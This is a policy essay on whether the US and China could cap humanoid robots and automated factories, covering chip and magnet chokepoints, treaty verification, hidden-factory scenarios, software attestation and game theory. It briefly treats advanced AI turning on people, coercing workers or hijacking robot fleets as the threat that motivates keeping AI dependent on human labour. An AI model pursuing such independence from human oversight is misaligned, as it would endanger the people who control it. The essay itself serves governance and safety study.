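In March 2026 Nvidia showed a walking robot of Olaf, the snowman from Disney's *Frozen*. The robot ran on Nvidia's AI technology, and parts from Unitree moved its neck and legs, according to *Under the skin of America's humanoid robots*, a Wall Street Journal report (Huang, 2026). In the report's account, the United States controls the best chips for a robot's brain, while China's manufacturers have no rival in making the body.

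Developers train a robot's AI model on powerful chips in a data centre, and a much smaller computer, such as a Jetson, then runs the model inside the robot. American export controls have mainly targeted the chips used for training. Trump said in 2025 that Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips would not be sold to China. In November 2026 Washington also restricted Chinese companies' remote access to Nvidia's advanced chips, which they had been renting through data centres overseas, as Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) reports.

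Whether a robot computer needs a licence depends mostly on how powerful it is and who is buying it. Washington could tighten either test, but losing access to these computers would probably not stop Chinese humanoids for long. A less efficient Chinese chip would drain the battery sooner or make the robot react more slowly, but a factory robot could offload some of its computing to a larger computer nearby. Restrictions on the chips used to train AI may hold Chinese robotics back more, because they slow the development of the AI models that Chinese robots most need.

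Advanced chips are still the hardest of these parts to copy. Nvidia relies on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The United States therefore needs its partners' cooperation to control the supply, but China would have to replace TSMC and ASML as well as Nvidia.

### Starving a rival and rationing everyone

A state can use a chokepoint to coerce a rival by withholding a part from it while continuing to use that part at home. Both the magnet licences and the American chip controls work this way. They may slow the rival, but they give the state that imposes them no reason to slow down.

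Under joint restraint, the countries that make a part would agree on how much of it goes into robots everywhere, including their own robots. They might supply enough reducers for 500,000 humanoids a year and divide the reducers among themselves and their customers. Counting parts could also help inspectors check a limit on finished robots.

Control over magnets is much better suited to coercing countries than to limiting how many humanoids they build. At 4.5 kilograms of magnets each, 500,000 humanoids would need 2,250 tonnes, probably around 1% of world production. Most of the rest goes into cars, wind turbines, appliances and electronics. A ration tight enough to limit humanoids would stop car plants first, and a country could cheat by diverting only a tiny share of its supply. An embargo is frightening because it threatens all these industries as well as robotics.

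Humanoids would take a much larger share of the world's reducers, so rationing reducers would affect them more directly. It would also raise prices, so any country with good machine tools could profit by starting to make them. Japan, Germany and China would all have to take part, and they would need a way to bring in new producers.

The onboard computer may be the best part to ration, since a robot usually needs only one or two and very few companies can make good ones. But cars and drones use similar computers, so rationing would have to cover those computers too. Tesla's robot, for example, already runs on a version of the computer in its cars.

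None of these rations would affect robots already in service, which better software could still make more capable.

### Could magnets and chips support a bargain?

China controls magnets that American robots need, and the United States controls chips that Chinese robots need, so in principle each could enforce a limit on the other. If both agreed to cap the number of humanoids they make, each would license parts for the other's robots only up to the cap. If either side exceeded its cap, the other could stop deliveries within weeks, without waiting for a court or an international body.

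The 2025 truce is some evidence that the two governments can make this kind of exchange. China agreed to pause its sweeping magnet controls in return for a rollback of American restrictions (Fortune, 2025), and the truce lasted its full year. But that deal immediately gave companies on both sides more trade, while a cap on robots would require both governments to give up something valuable for protection from a danger that may be years away.

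The threats are also uneven. If China exceeded the cap and lost its supply of robot computers, it could keep building humanoids with weaker ones. If the United States exceeded it and lost Chinese magnets, its car and missile makers would suffer too. Washington could balance this by threatening to withhold training chips as well, but it already restricts those. It would have to offer to sell China more of them to have something to withhold, and those sales would speed up Chinese AI.

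Both governments also use these controls in their other disputes. If Beijing held back magnets because of a new tariff, American officials would have less reason to respect the cap on robots. So a bargain would need separate licences for robot parts that neither side could suspend over other disputes. Neither government has proposed this, and China keeps adding to its export controls. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University, quoted in a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, thinks Beijing is methodically extending the controls to technologies in which Chinese companies are important producers.

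The most serious problem with such a deal is that each side would have to stay dependent on the other. On the day China announced its robot controls, American agencies warned that Beijing was trying to stop American companies from finding other suppliers. A government that sees dependence as a threat will not agree to preserve it, and once it has its own magnets or chips, the other side can no longer enforce the deal.

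### How using a chokepoint speeds its replacement

Customers start looking for alternatives as soon as they think a supplier may cut them off. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from 95% to effectively zero in a few years. American controls caused part of the fall, but Beijing also banned its biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's chips, even though Chinese ones were worse. A country may accept several years of poorer products to escape a rival's control.

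The same process has begun for magnets. The American company REalloys is developing a supply chain that would process rare earths in Canada and refine the metals in Ohio. According to Patsnap, Gree and Midea in China and LG in South Korea lead in patents for motors without rare earths. Mills reports that Georg Stieler, who advises robotics companies, has suggested that China's new robot controls could create an opening for American component makers.

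Replacing China's supply takes much longer than politicians promise. Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would catch up with China in rare earths within 10 months. Freedom Bunker calls this overly optimistic, since China does 91% of the world's rare earth refining and 94% of magnet production, and observers expect it to stay dominant until at least 2030.

Small buyers can protect themselves sooner by stockpiling magnets. A company that makes 10,000 humanoids a year would need 45 tonnes of magnets annually, about two lorryloads, so it could buy several years' supply while the controls are paused. The stockpile would tie it to its current motors, because manufacturers cut each magnet to fit a particular design. A car maker that builds millions of vehicles would find it much harder to afford several years' supply.

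A threat to cut off parts stays effective longer if nobody carries it out, because customers then have less reason to pay for a second supplier. China has already restricted exports of magnets, and the United States has restricted exports of chips, so both are now paying to reduce their dependence on each other. Control over magnets could probably help enforce a limit on robots until about 2030, and control over advanced chips perhaps for longer. After that, the threat of losing the other side's parts would do much less to deter a government from breaking the limit.

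## Could limits on robots and automated factories be verified?

A deal to cap robots would last only if each government could check that the other was keeping to it. Researchers have studied this kind of checking most closely for AI chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms. Chips are detectable, because training the most advanced AI takes tens of thousands of them, which use as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes. They are excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. They are quantifiable, because inspectors can count them and measure how many operations each performs per second. Their supply chain is concentrated, with only one or a few companies at several key steps.

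Inspectors could count robots too. But what a robot can do depends heavily on its software, and a factory that assembles robots looks much like any other.

### Why chips are easier to track than robots

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the chip supply chain as still concentrated. The chain depends on TSMC and ASML, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips use. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

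Finding chips that companies have already sold is harder. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million would still be unaccounted for after further work. Satellites can usually find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because it needs far more cooling equipment than most buildings of its size. But a hundred chips fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. A state that tried hard might be able to hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

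Inspectors also have to find out what known chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent checks. Three are technical: security features inside chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The checks that rely on people could start fairly soon, but cheats could probably get around the technical ones until researchers improve them. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that inspectors can learn little about hidden computing from a power meter alone. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's full capacity in its declared number format.

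Chips therefore pass the four tests with some gaps. Robots do worse on most of them:

| Test | AI chips | Humanoids | Fixed arms and automated factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Yes in large data centres, often not in small ones | Poorly, since they work indoors and their factories look ordinary | Buildings yes, level of automation no |
| Excludable | Yes, especially when users rent them | Mostly only before sale | Mostly only before sale |
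| Quantifiable | Yes | Bodies yes, abilities no | Arms yes, need for human workers only roughly |
| Concentrated supply chain | Yes | In one country, but among many companies | No |

There are still few humanoids, which would help inspectors. China had made only tens of thousands by mid-2026, whereas factories worldwide use more than 5 million industrial robots. If inspectors tracked all new production, they would only need to search for hidden robots among those made before the agreement. A register of humanoids would therefore be much easier to start now than after several more years of growth.

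### Inspectors at the factory gate

The best precedent for watching a factory is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which took effect in June 1988 and banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), explains that each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. The Americans watched a missile assembly plant at Votkinsk, in the Ural Mountains, and the Soviets watched a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors. Inspectors could patrol the perimeter and check what left the plant, but could not go inside.

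Votkinsk still made the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore used an X-ray machine to measure the second stage without opening the railcar. This stage was 3.07 metres long in the SS-25 and 2.87 metres in the SS-20. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also choose a missile and look inside its canister.

The X-ray machine began regular work only at the end of March 1990, almost 22 months after the treaty took effect, FAS reports. By then, US Secretary of State James Baker had personally intervened in a dispute over how to use it, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). The rest of the inspections worked largely as planned and continued until May 2001. But if output of humanoids doubled every six months, it would grow about 12-fold during a similar delay, so governments would need to test their inspection equipment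 before a cap took effect.

Inspectors at a plant's gate could count finished humanoids and compare the total with the plant's quota. They would miss robots from undeclared plants, and might miss robots that a company shipped in parts and assembled elsewhere. They also would not see robots that stayed inside to build more robots, as would happen in an industrial explosion. Inspectors would need to go into the plant from time to time.

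A cap is also harder to check than a ban. One humanoid leaving a factory would not show a violation if its maker could legally sell thousands, whereas a single SS-20 leaving Votkinsk would have been enough.

The number of inspectors needed to verify a cap would depend on the number of plants. If each of China's roughly 140 humanoid makers had one plant with 30 resident inspectors, verification would take 4,200 inspectors. If a cap of 100,000 humanoids a year confined production to ten plants, 300 inspectors would be enough, though many small makers would have to share a plant or close.

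### Serial numbers, parts and workers

A register of serial numbers would help inspectors tell permitted robots from hidden ones. They could visit a warehouse, read the number on each robot and look for missing or repeated numbers. China already plans an "identity card" for each robot in its deployment programme. Inspectors could also use serial numbers to estimate total output. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the numbers on captured tanks, and came much closer to the truth than conventional intelligence did. But a state could keep secret robots away from the places inspectors visit, or copy a legal robot's number and never show both robots at once.

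Inspectors could also compare the number of robots a company reports making with the parts it buys. If each humanoid uses six planetary reducers, a company that bought 120,000 reducers and reported making 10,000 humanoids would have to explain where the other 60,000 reducers went. Some might be spares or rejects, and others might go into factory arms. This check would catch careless cheating, but it would miss reducers from a secret supplier, and a company could redesign its robots to use fewer reducers.

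A rule requiring factories to keep human workers would need a different kind of inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) points out that American meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. Inspectors in a factory could count the workers on each shift and check the payroll. This would show whether the factory had workers, but not whether the machines needed them.

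Inspectors could test whether a factory needs its workers by sending them out for a shift. If production continued, the factory could run without them for at least that long. If it stopped, the owner might have switched off a machine to make the workers look necessary. Inspectors would learn more from unannounced visits and repair records, especially those showing who replaced broken parts.

### What inspectors have missed

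The Chemical Weapons Convention is in some ways a closer precedent than the INF Treaty, because it covers materials that ordinary industry uses. Companies declare certain chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit their sites. The British authority that collects these declarations contacts about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Diplomat Magazine (2015) reported that the OPCW had completed 3,000 industrial inspections by August 2015. That is about 160 a year from 1997, when the convention took effect.

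These visits show that inspectors can check a large civilian industry without shutting it down. Such visits are much less effective against a state that hides a weapons programme. Syria joined the convention in 2013, but the OPCW (2025) has "no doubt" that its former government continually tried to mislead inspectors about the size of its programme. After that government fell, some of its chemical weapons experts told the new authorities or inspectors about another site with undeclared items. The OPCW (2026) visited the site after the new authorities provided the information it needed to do so safely.

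Insiders could be as important as technical checks for finding hidden robot factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends whistleblower programmes and staff interviews for AI agreements. These can reveal many kinds of violation, whereas a technical check usually establishes one narrow fact. But workers have to be willing to speak and able to do so safely, which was not the case in Syria for years.

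The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Its members exchanged detailed lists of where they kept these weapons and let foreign inspectors visit at short notice. They destroyed or converted tens of thousands of weapons, so inspectors can verify limits on large numbers of machines. Robots are harder to classify than tanks, though, because a software update could turn a permitted robot into a restricted one.

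The Soviet Union still found ways around the treaty. Before signing, it moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered. It then assigned three army divisions to the navy and claimed that their equipment didn't count. A limit on robots would invite similar moves. A company could call a humanoid a research prototype, for example, or make it in a country outside the agreement. Russia stopped taking part in the treaty in 2007, which ended the treaty's inspections of Russian forces.

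### A hidden factory making 10,000 humanoids a year

Suppose an agreement lets a country make 100,000 humanoids a year, and the country secretly builds a factory that makes another 10,000. The table shows the total number of robots made if the factory's output stayed the same, and if it doubled every year.

| Years since the start | Permitted total | Hidden total, steady output | Hidden total, output doubling every year |
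|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 300,000 | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| 4 | 400,000 | 40,000 | 150,000 |
| 5 | 500,000 | 50,000 | 310,000 |
| 6 | 600,000 | 60,000 | 630,000 |

With steady output, the hidden factory would never give the country more than 10% extra robots, which would do little to end AI's dependence on people. If 20 million people sustain today's AI systems, which fits Cotra's guess, and a capable robot does the work of six of them, replacing them all would take about 3.3 million robots. The permitted factories would need 33 years to make that many, or 30 years with the hidden factory. This estimate ignores robots that wear out, but the level of the cap seems to matter much more than this amount of cheating.

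An army might care sooner, because it could send all 10,000 extra robots to one base or arms plant. The excess would matter to almost everyone if the hidden output kept doubling. It would reach more than a third of the permitted total after four years and exceed that total in the sixth.

The factory would be fairly easy to hide at first. Denain and Rivière use the American company Agility's RoboFab as a guide. It covers 70,000 square feet, and Agility plans to employ 500 people there and eventually make 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière suspect that 6,000 a year is more realistic for a building that size. At that rate, a factory making 10,000 would need about 117,000 square feet, which is roughly one and a half football pitches, or an eighth of the size of Xiaomi's phone factory at Changping.

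Satellites would show the factory but not what it made. It would probably draw around a megawatt, too little to stand out among other light factories, and it would not need a data centre's cooling equipment. Its planetary and cycloidal reducers would each be about 2% of current world output, a share small enough that ordinary bookkeeping errors could hide it.

The 500 workers, along with their families, suppliers and drivers, would be a greater risk to the secret. Automation would reduce this risk, because a lights-out factory might need only a few dozen trusted technicians, leaving fewer possible whistleblowers. But the robots would have to work somewhere, and thousands of unregistered humanoids might be easier to notice than the factory that made them.

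The factory would become much harder to hide as it grew large enough to matter. In its sixth year it would make 320,000 humanoids, which at RoboFab's more realistic output per square foot would take about 3.7 million square feet, more than Ford's plant in Louisville. It would also need 1.9 million planetary reducers, almost two-thirds of current world production. Inspectors would have a good chance of discovering the factory before then, unless the country spread production across dozens of small sites and built its own secret supply of parts.

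A country might gain more by breaking the cap openly. If it converted a car plant the size of Ford's, it could make roughly 250,000 humanoids a year, two and a half times the cap. The conversion might take 6 to 10 months if the country had enough parts. Inspectors could give warning by watching large car plants and stocks of reducers as well as declared robot factories.

### When software turns a permitted robot into a forbidden one

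The hardest problem is that a robot can gain new abilities after inspectors have approved it. Suppose a humanoid leaves the factory with software for sorting parcels, and a later update enables it to repair power lines. Its serial number, weight and joints stay the same. The update could reach a whole fleet at once.

A cap on the number of robots therefore doesn't limit how much human work they can do. Suppose each of 100,000 humanoids does half a person's work, and better software lets it do the work of three people. The fleet would then do the work of 300,000 people instead of 50,000. Without the update, the country would need another 500,000 robots to get the same increase, which the hidden factory would take 50 years to build.

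Inspectors could require attested software, where a protected chip in the robot's controller signs a record of the exact program it has loaded. They would compare this record with a list of approved programs. RAND has proposed that robots take updates only at authorised wired stations, which would be convenient places for this check. The check would catch an ordinary owner who installed forbidden software, or an attacker who changed a robot's program.

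Attestation would be less reliable against a government that controlled the robot's manufacturer. The manufacturer could build a secret way around the protected chip, or the owner could connect the motors to another computer. Baker and colleagues see similar dangers in AI chips from suppliers that one side doesn't trust. Attestation also identifies a program without showing everything it can do. An AI model that a company submits for warehouse work may also be able to repair a generator, so inspectors would have to test the model before approving it.

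Limits on hardware would be easier to check. An inspector can measure a robot's grip, speed and range of movement, and a software update cannot add physical parts such as hands. RAND's researchers suggest that regulators make companies justify each extra ability, including additional joints and computing power. This would work best for specialised robots, because a general-purpose humanoid needs most of the abilities that regulators would want to restrict.

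Vermeer and colleagues also doubt that inspectors could enforce such rules on a large scale. Robots will far outnumber the officials who oversee them. Some makers might ignore a ban, and others might design robots that complied with its wording but defeated its purpose. If a rule banned hands with more than 15 joints, for instance, a company could sell a robot with 14 in each hand and a socket for attaching more.

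Random checks are a good way to address RAND's worry about the sheer number of robots. If 1% of registered robots broke a rule, inspecting about 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, whether the register held 100,000 robots or 10 million. If only 0.1% broke it, inspectors would need to check about 3,000. But random checks would do little to address RAND's worry about evasion, because they would miss unregistered robots and any violation that isn't visible during the inspection.

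### Could governments limit the AI that runs the robots?

Software determines much of what a robot can do, so governments could try to control robots' AI through the chips that train and run it. They would mainly have to monitor large data centres instead of millions of robots. They could ban companies from training models that can do skilled repairs, and inspect large training runs to enforce the ban. This approach would also avoid restricting ordinary robot arms.

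Such a rule would need a threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban AI training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. A limit meant for the largest language models might miss a smaller model that is very good at controlling robots, and companies could train that model in a data centre too small for satellites to identify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that violators might develop new methods at small secret sites, though inspectors could still stop them from using those methods on large monitored clusters.

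Once a company has trained a model, it can make copies, and how much data-centre computing they need depends on where they run. If 10,000 robots sent their camera images to a data centre and each needed one H100 chip, the data centre would draw about 10 megawatts, and satellites could probably detect it. If ten robots shared each chip, it would draw only about one megawatt and might escape notice. If every robot ran the model on its own computer, there would be no data centre to find.

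Onboard chips remove much of the advantage of limiting computing instead of robots, because inspectors would again have to find and check machines scattered across factories, warehouses and homes. Sastry and colleagues didn't expect chips in devices such as smartphones to run the most powerful models, and most robots' onboard computers probably can't run them today. But a robot may not need one to do a particular repair.

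Governments could limit how powerful these onboard computers are and forbid robots to connect to larger ones while they work. Inspectors can identify a computer more easily than judge a neural network, and RAND's researchers think a robot that can't run a large model itself would be less useful to a hostile AI. The limit would have to tighten over time because developers keep finding ways to fit capable models onto smaller chips. Robots already in service would still have the computers allowed under earlier limits.

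## What would a joint slowdown need?

Inspectors can help governments trust a limit on robots, but the governments first have to want one. Whether they do depends on how each state ranks four outcomes: both hold back, both race, it races alone, or it holds back alone. Two simple games describe the rankings that matter most.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The numbers show how one state ranks its results, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Its rival ranks its own results the same way.

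| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 3 | 1 |
| It races | 4 | 2 |

Both states therefore race and get 2, although both would have preferred 3.

The assurance game swaps the payoffs of 3 and 4, so each state now prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome and races only because it fears holding back alone.

| Assurance game | Rival holds back | Rival races |
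|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 4 | 1 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

If these numbers measured real gains, a government should hold back whenever it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to do the same. If holding back alone could mean losing a war, and the payoff for doing so fell from 1 to −5, the government would have to be almost 88% sure that its rival would hold back too.

### What moves states from one game to the other

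Much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that states cooperate more readily when they gain more from mutual restraint, lose more from a mutual race, gain less by exploiting a rival's restraint, or lose less when a rival exploits theirs. They also cooperate more readily when they expect the other side to cooperate.

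He thought it mattered especially whether defending is easier than attacking, and whether weapons for defence look different from weapons for attack. The world is most dangerous when attacking is easier and nobody can tell the two kinds of weapon apart.

Robotics doesn't meet the second condition well, because a factory making humanoids to replace retiring workers looks the same as one making them to prepare for war. It comes closer to meeting the first, because a rival that secretly expands its robot industry still has to convert plants and make weapons. That takes months or years, and the other side can use the time to respond, so being cheated would do less harm than it would with missiles. This advantage would shrink if robots began to build robots and output doubled every year.

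### Which game is robotics?

The requirements for a joint slowdown depend on how dangerous each government thinks AI-run robots are. In Katja Grace's model, if a disaster would be a hundred times as bad as losing the race, robotics is an assurance game when the added risk of disaster is above about 1%, meaning each state would rather slow down if the others do. Below that, it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state would rather race whatever the others do.

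The added danger depends on two further guesses: how likely an advanced AI is to turn on people, and how likely its need for human workers is to be what stops it. A government that put these at 10% and 20% would get an added danger of 2%, enough for an assurance game. If it lowered the second to 5%, perhaps because it thought an AI could coerce the workers it needed, the danger would fall to 0.5% and the government would want to race. All these numbers are invented to illustrate how a modest disagreement about AI could change a government's strategy.

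The two governments may also make different guesses. If Beijing made the first pair and Washington the second, Washington would race whatever Beijing did. Beijing would expect this and race too, even though it would prefer mutual restraint.

People often use "prisoner's dilemma" for both situations. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to American AI companies that think progress may soon need to slow but can't risk slowing down alone. The term fits if some of them would use the others' restraint to get ahead, but if each would slow down once the others did, they are in an assurance game, which is easier to solve.

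### The naval treaty of 1922

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were planning more battleships than any of them wanted to pay for. At a conference in Washington that November, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap American ships, including some still under construction, and named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return.

The resulting treaty, which France and Italy also signed, limited each navy's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five states also agreed to build almost no new battleships or battlecruisers for ten years, and they capped aircraft carriers.

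Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage but settled for 60%. American codebreakers knew it would accept 60% because they had read its diplomats' telegrams. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases on Guam, in the Philippines and in Hong Kong. This made it harder for their fleets to attack Japan or, in Jervis's terms, made defence easier.

The limits on battleships held for almost 15 years without inspectors, mainly because a battleship took years to build in a yard that foreigners could watch. The other navies also knew that the United States could outbuild them if the race resumed. But the treaty put no limit on the number of cruisers below 10,000 tons, so navies competed in those, and Japan and Italy built some above the weight limit. A second treaty, in 1930, capped cruisers for the three largest navies, but let a member exceed its limits if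 it thought it was threatened by a non-member's shipbuilding. By then Japanese nationalists resented Japan's lower ratio. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed two years later.

A cap on humanoids could have the same weakness as the Washington Naval Treaty's cap on battleships, since companies could switch to wheeled robots with two arms. The ratio between countries would be even harder to settle. The treaty began in 1921 with an offer from the United States, the state best able to win the naval race, to scrap some of its own ships. In humanoids that state is China, so an American proposal for a cap would be asking a rival to give up its advantage.

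### The ozone treaty of 1987

The Montreal Protocol has lasted much longer. It controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the Sun's ultraviolet radiation. The best known are CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments first agreed to halve the use of five CFCs by the end of the 20th century. As evidence of the damage grew and substitutes improved, they agreed to phase them out completely, which developed countries did in 1996. Every UN member has joined, and the world has stopped using about 99% of the controlled chemicals.

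The United States had an unusually strong reason to sign the Montreal Protocol. Its environmental agency estimated that the country would gain far more from preventing skin cancers than it would spend on cutting CFCs, even if it acted alone. Restraint was therefore its best choice whatever other countries did, which isn't the case in either of the two games. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, also expected to sell the substitutes. Robot makers couldn't expect similar sales from a slowdown, because the main substitute for a humanoid robot is a human worker.

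The protocol gave other countries reasons to join. Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and since 1990 richer countries have paid more than $4 billion into a fund that helps poorer ones switch to substitutes.

There was also serious cheating. After 2012, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and air samples from South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. Air samples would not expose a secret robot factory in the same way, because it would not release a telltale gas.

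### Where diplomacy stands

Early talks between the United States and China on AI went poorly. When officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings, an American think tank, described this as a mismatch. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

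In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to new talks between their governments, according to China's foreign ministry on gov.cn. In late September they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence". Neither announcement mentions robots or factories.

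The channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Those could include the hijacking of a robot fleet but would not include a steady rise in the number of robots.

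Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he said instead that the two presidents had agreed that a human must be involved before any major military operation begins, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

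VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement does not appear in any of the written statements from the meeting. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work. The agreement covers decisions to use force, so an army could comply even if robots built all its weapons. The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which began in 2014, also focus more on how armies use these weapons than on how factories make them. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty.

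In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI does the research. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stresses that the signers want the means to coordinate later and did not ask anyone to slow down now.

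Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. His three steps and the employees' request are about developing AI models, not limiting robots or automated factories, though the methods for pacing AI might later help limit both.

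### Six requirements, and how far away they are

An agreement would need a shared view of the danger, and the two presidents don't have one. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi, in Shenzhen, called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". He later told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. If he sees a proposal for restraint as a rival's tactic, he is thinking in terms of the prisoner's dilemma. His view may not be fixed, since he has also said the technology has "some bad elements". Neither leader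 appears to have linked the danger to robots.

A joint slowdown could at least begin with a few states. China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany installed about 80% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025. China and the United States could begin slowing humanoids on their own, since China ships nearly all of them. Other countries would soon matter, because companies could move production to Mexico or Vietnam. Members could discourage this by refusing to trade robots and their parts with non-members, an approach the ozone treaty also used.

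The limit would also need a clear unit. Tonnage worked for battleships, but a simple count of humanoids would count a children's toy the same as a skilled repair robot. The ozone treaty is a better model because it weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys. A robot agreement could count a small companion robot as a tenth of a unit and a strong robot with dexterous hands as a full unit. Governments would argue about the weights and would have to revise them as software improved.

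Military production may be the hardest subject to agree on, because a state could build up its robots in arms plants if they were exempt, and armies would have to let foreign inspectors in if they weren't. As a compromise, states could count every robot delivered to an arms plant against their national limits, without letting inspectors see what the robots did there. This would at least limit how many robots a state could put in those plants.

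Members would also need a way to respond to cheating without ending the agreement. If one state exceeded its limit by 20,000 robots, for instance, the others could raise their limits by the same amount until it complied again. The threat of a renewed race can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, if the states face the same choice every year. In the first table, a state that cheats gains one point in the first year and loses one in every later year, because its rival then races too. A government therefore does at least as well by complying if it cares at least half as much about each year as about the year before. But this reasoning fails if a one-year lead is enough to win permanently, as it might be in an industrial explosion.

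Finally, China would want compensation, because it would give up the most sales. The Chinese Institute of Electronics forecasts a humanoid market worth about $127 billion in 2030. The tariff cuts that Trump and Xi are negotiating cover $30 billion of goods in each direction, so a cut of 10 percentage points would save Chinese exporters and their customers only about $3 billion a year. China would probably value access to advanced chips more, but Washington tightened its restrictions on them three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A better offer might be American limits on AI development in exchange for Chinese limits on robots, so that each side would slow down where it is ahead.

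None of this is ready to sign. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thinks the United States and China may prefer easier subjects such as farm trade, partly to build trust. An agreement on robots would have to start with something similarly modest.

### Three possible designs

| Design | Cost at the start | Effect on AI's dependence on people | Main weakness |
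|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unattended production of dangerous goods | Very low | Small | Covers few of the jobs AI needs people for |
| Conditional pledges | None until a rival matches them | Depends on the pledge | The rival may never match |
| Cap triggered by a capability threshold | Low | Potentially large | The trigger may come too late |

The narrow ban would build on RAND's idea of prohibiting fully autonomous work with hazardous materials. It could cover explosives, toxic chemicals and dangerous microbes, and perhaps armed drones. Governments that already accept human involvement in military decisions might extend the principle to making weapons. China brought robots into ammunition plants partly to protect workers, so the rule should let people supervise from a safe distance, for example by approving each batch from a control room. The rule would make it harder for a hijacked plant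 to produce weapons unnoticed. It would do little to keep people necessary in power stations or chip factories unless governments later extended it to them.

In a conditional pledge, a state announces a limit that takes effect only when its rival adopts a matching one. This removes the main fear in an assurance game, which is of holding back alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival should also match the pledge, because both sides prefer mutual restraint to the mutual race that would otherwise follow. But each side would then gain by secretly breaking its pledge, so the pledges would last only if cheating was likely to be discovered and punished. A rival that expected to win the race might not match the pledge.

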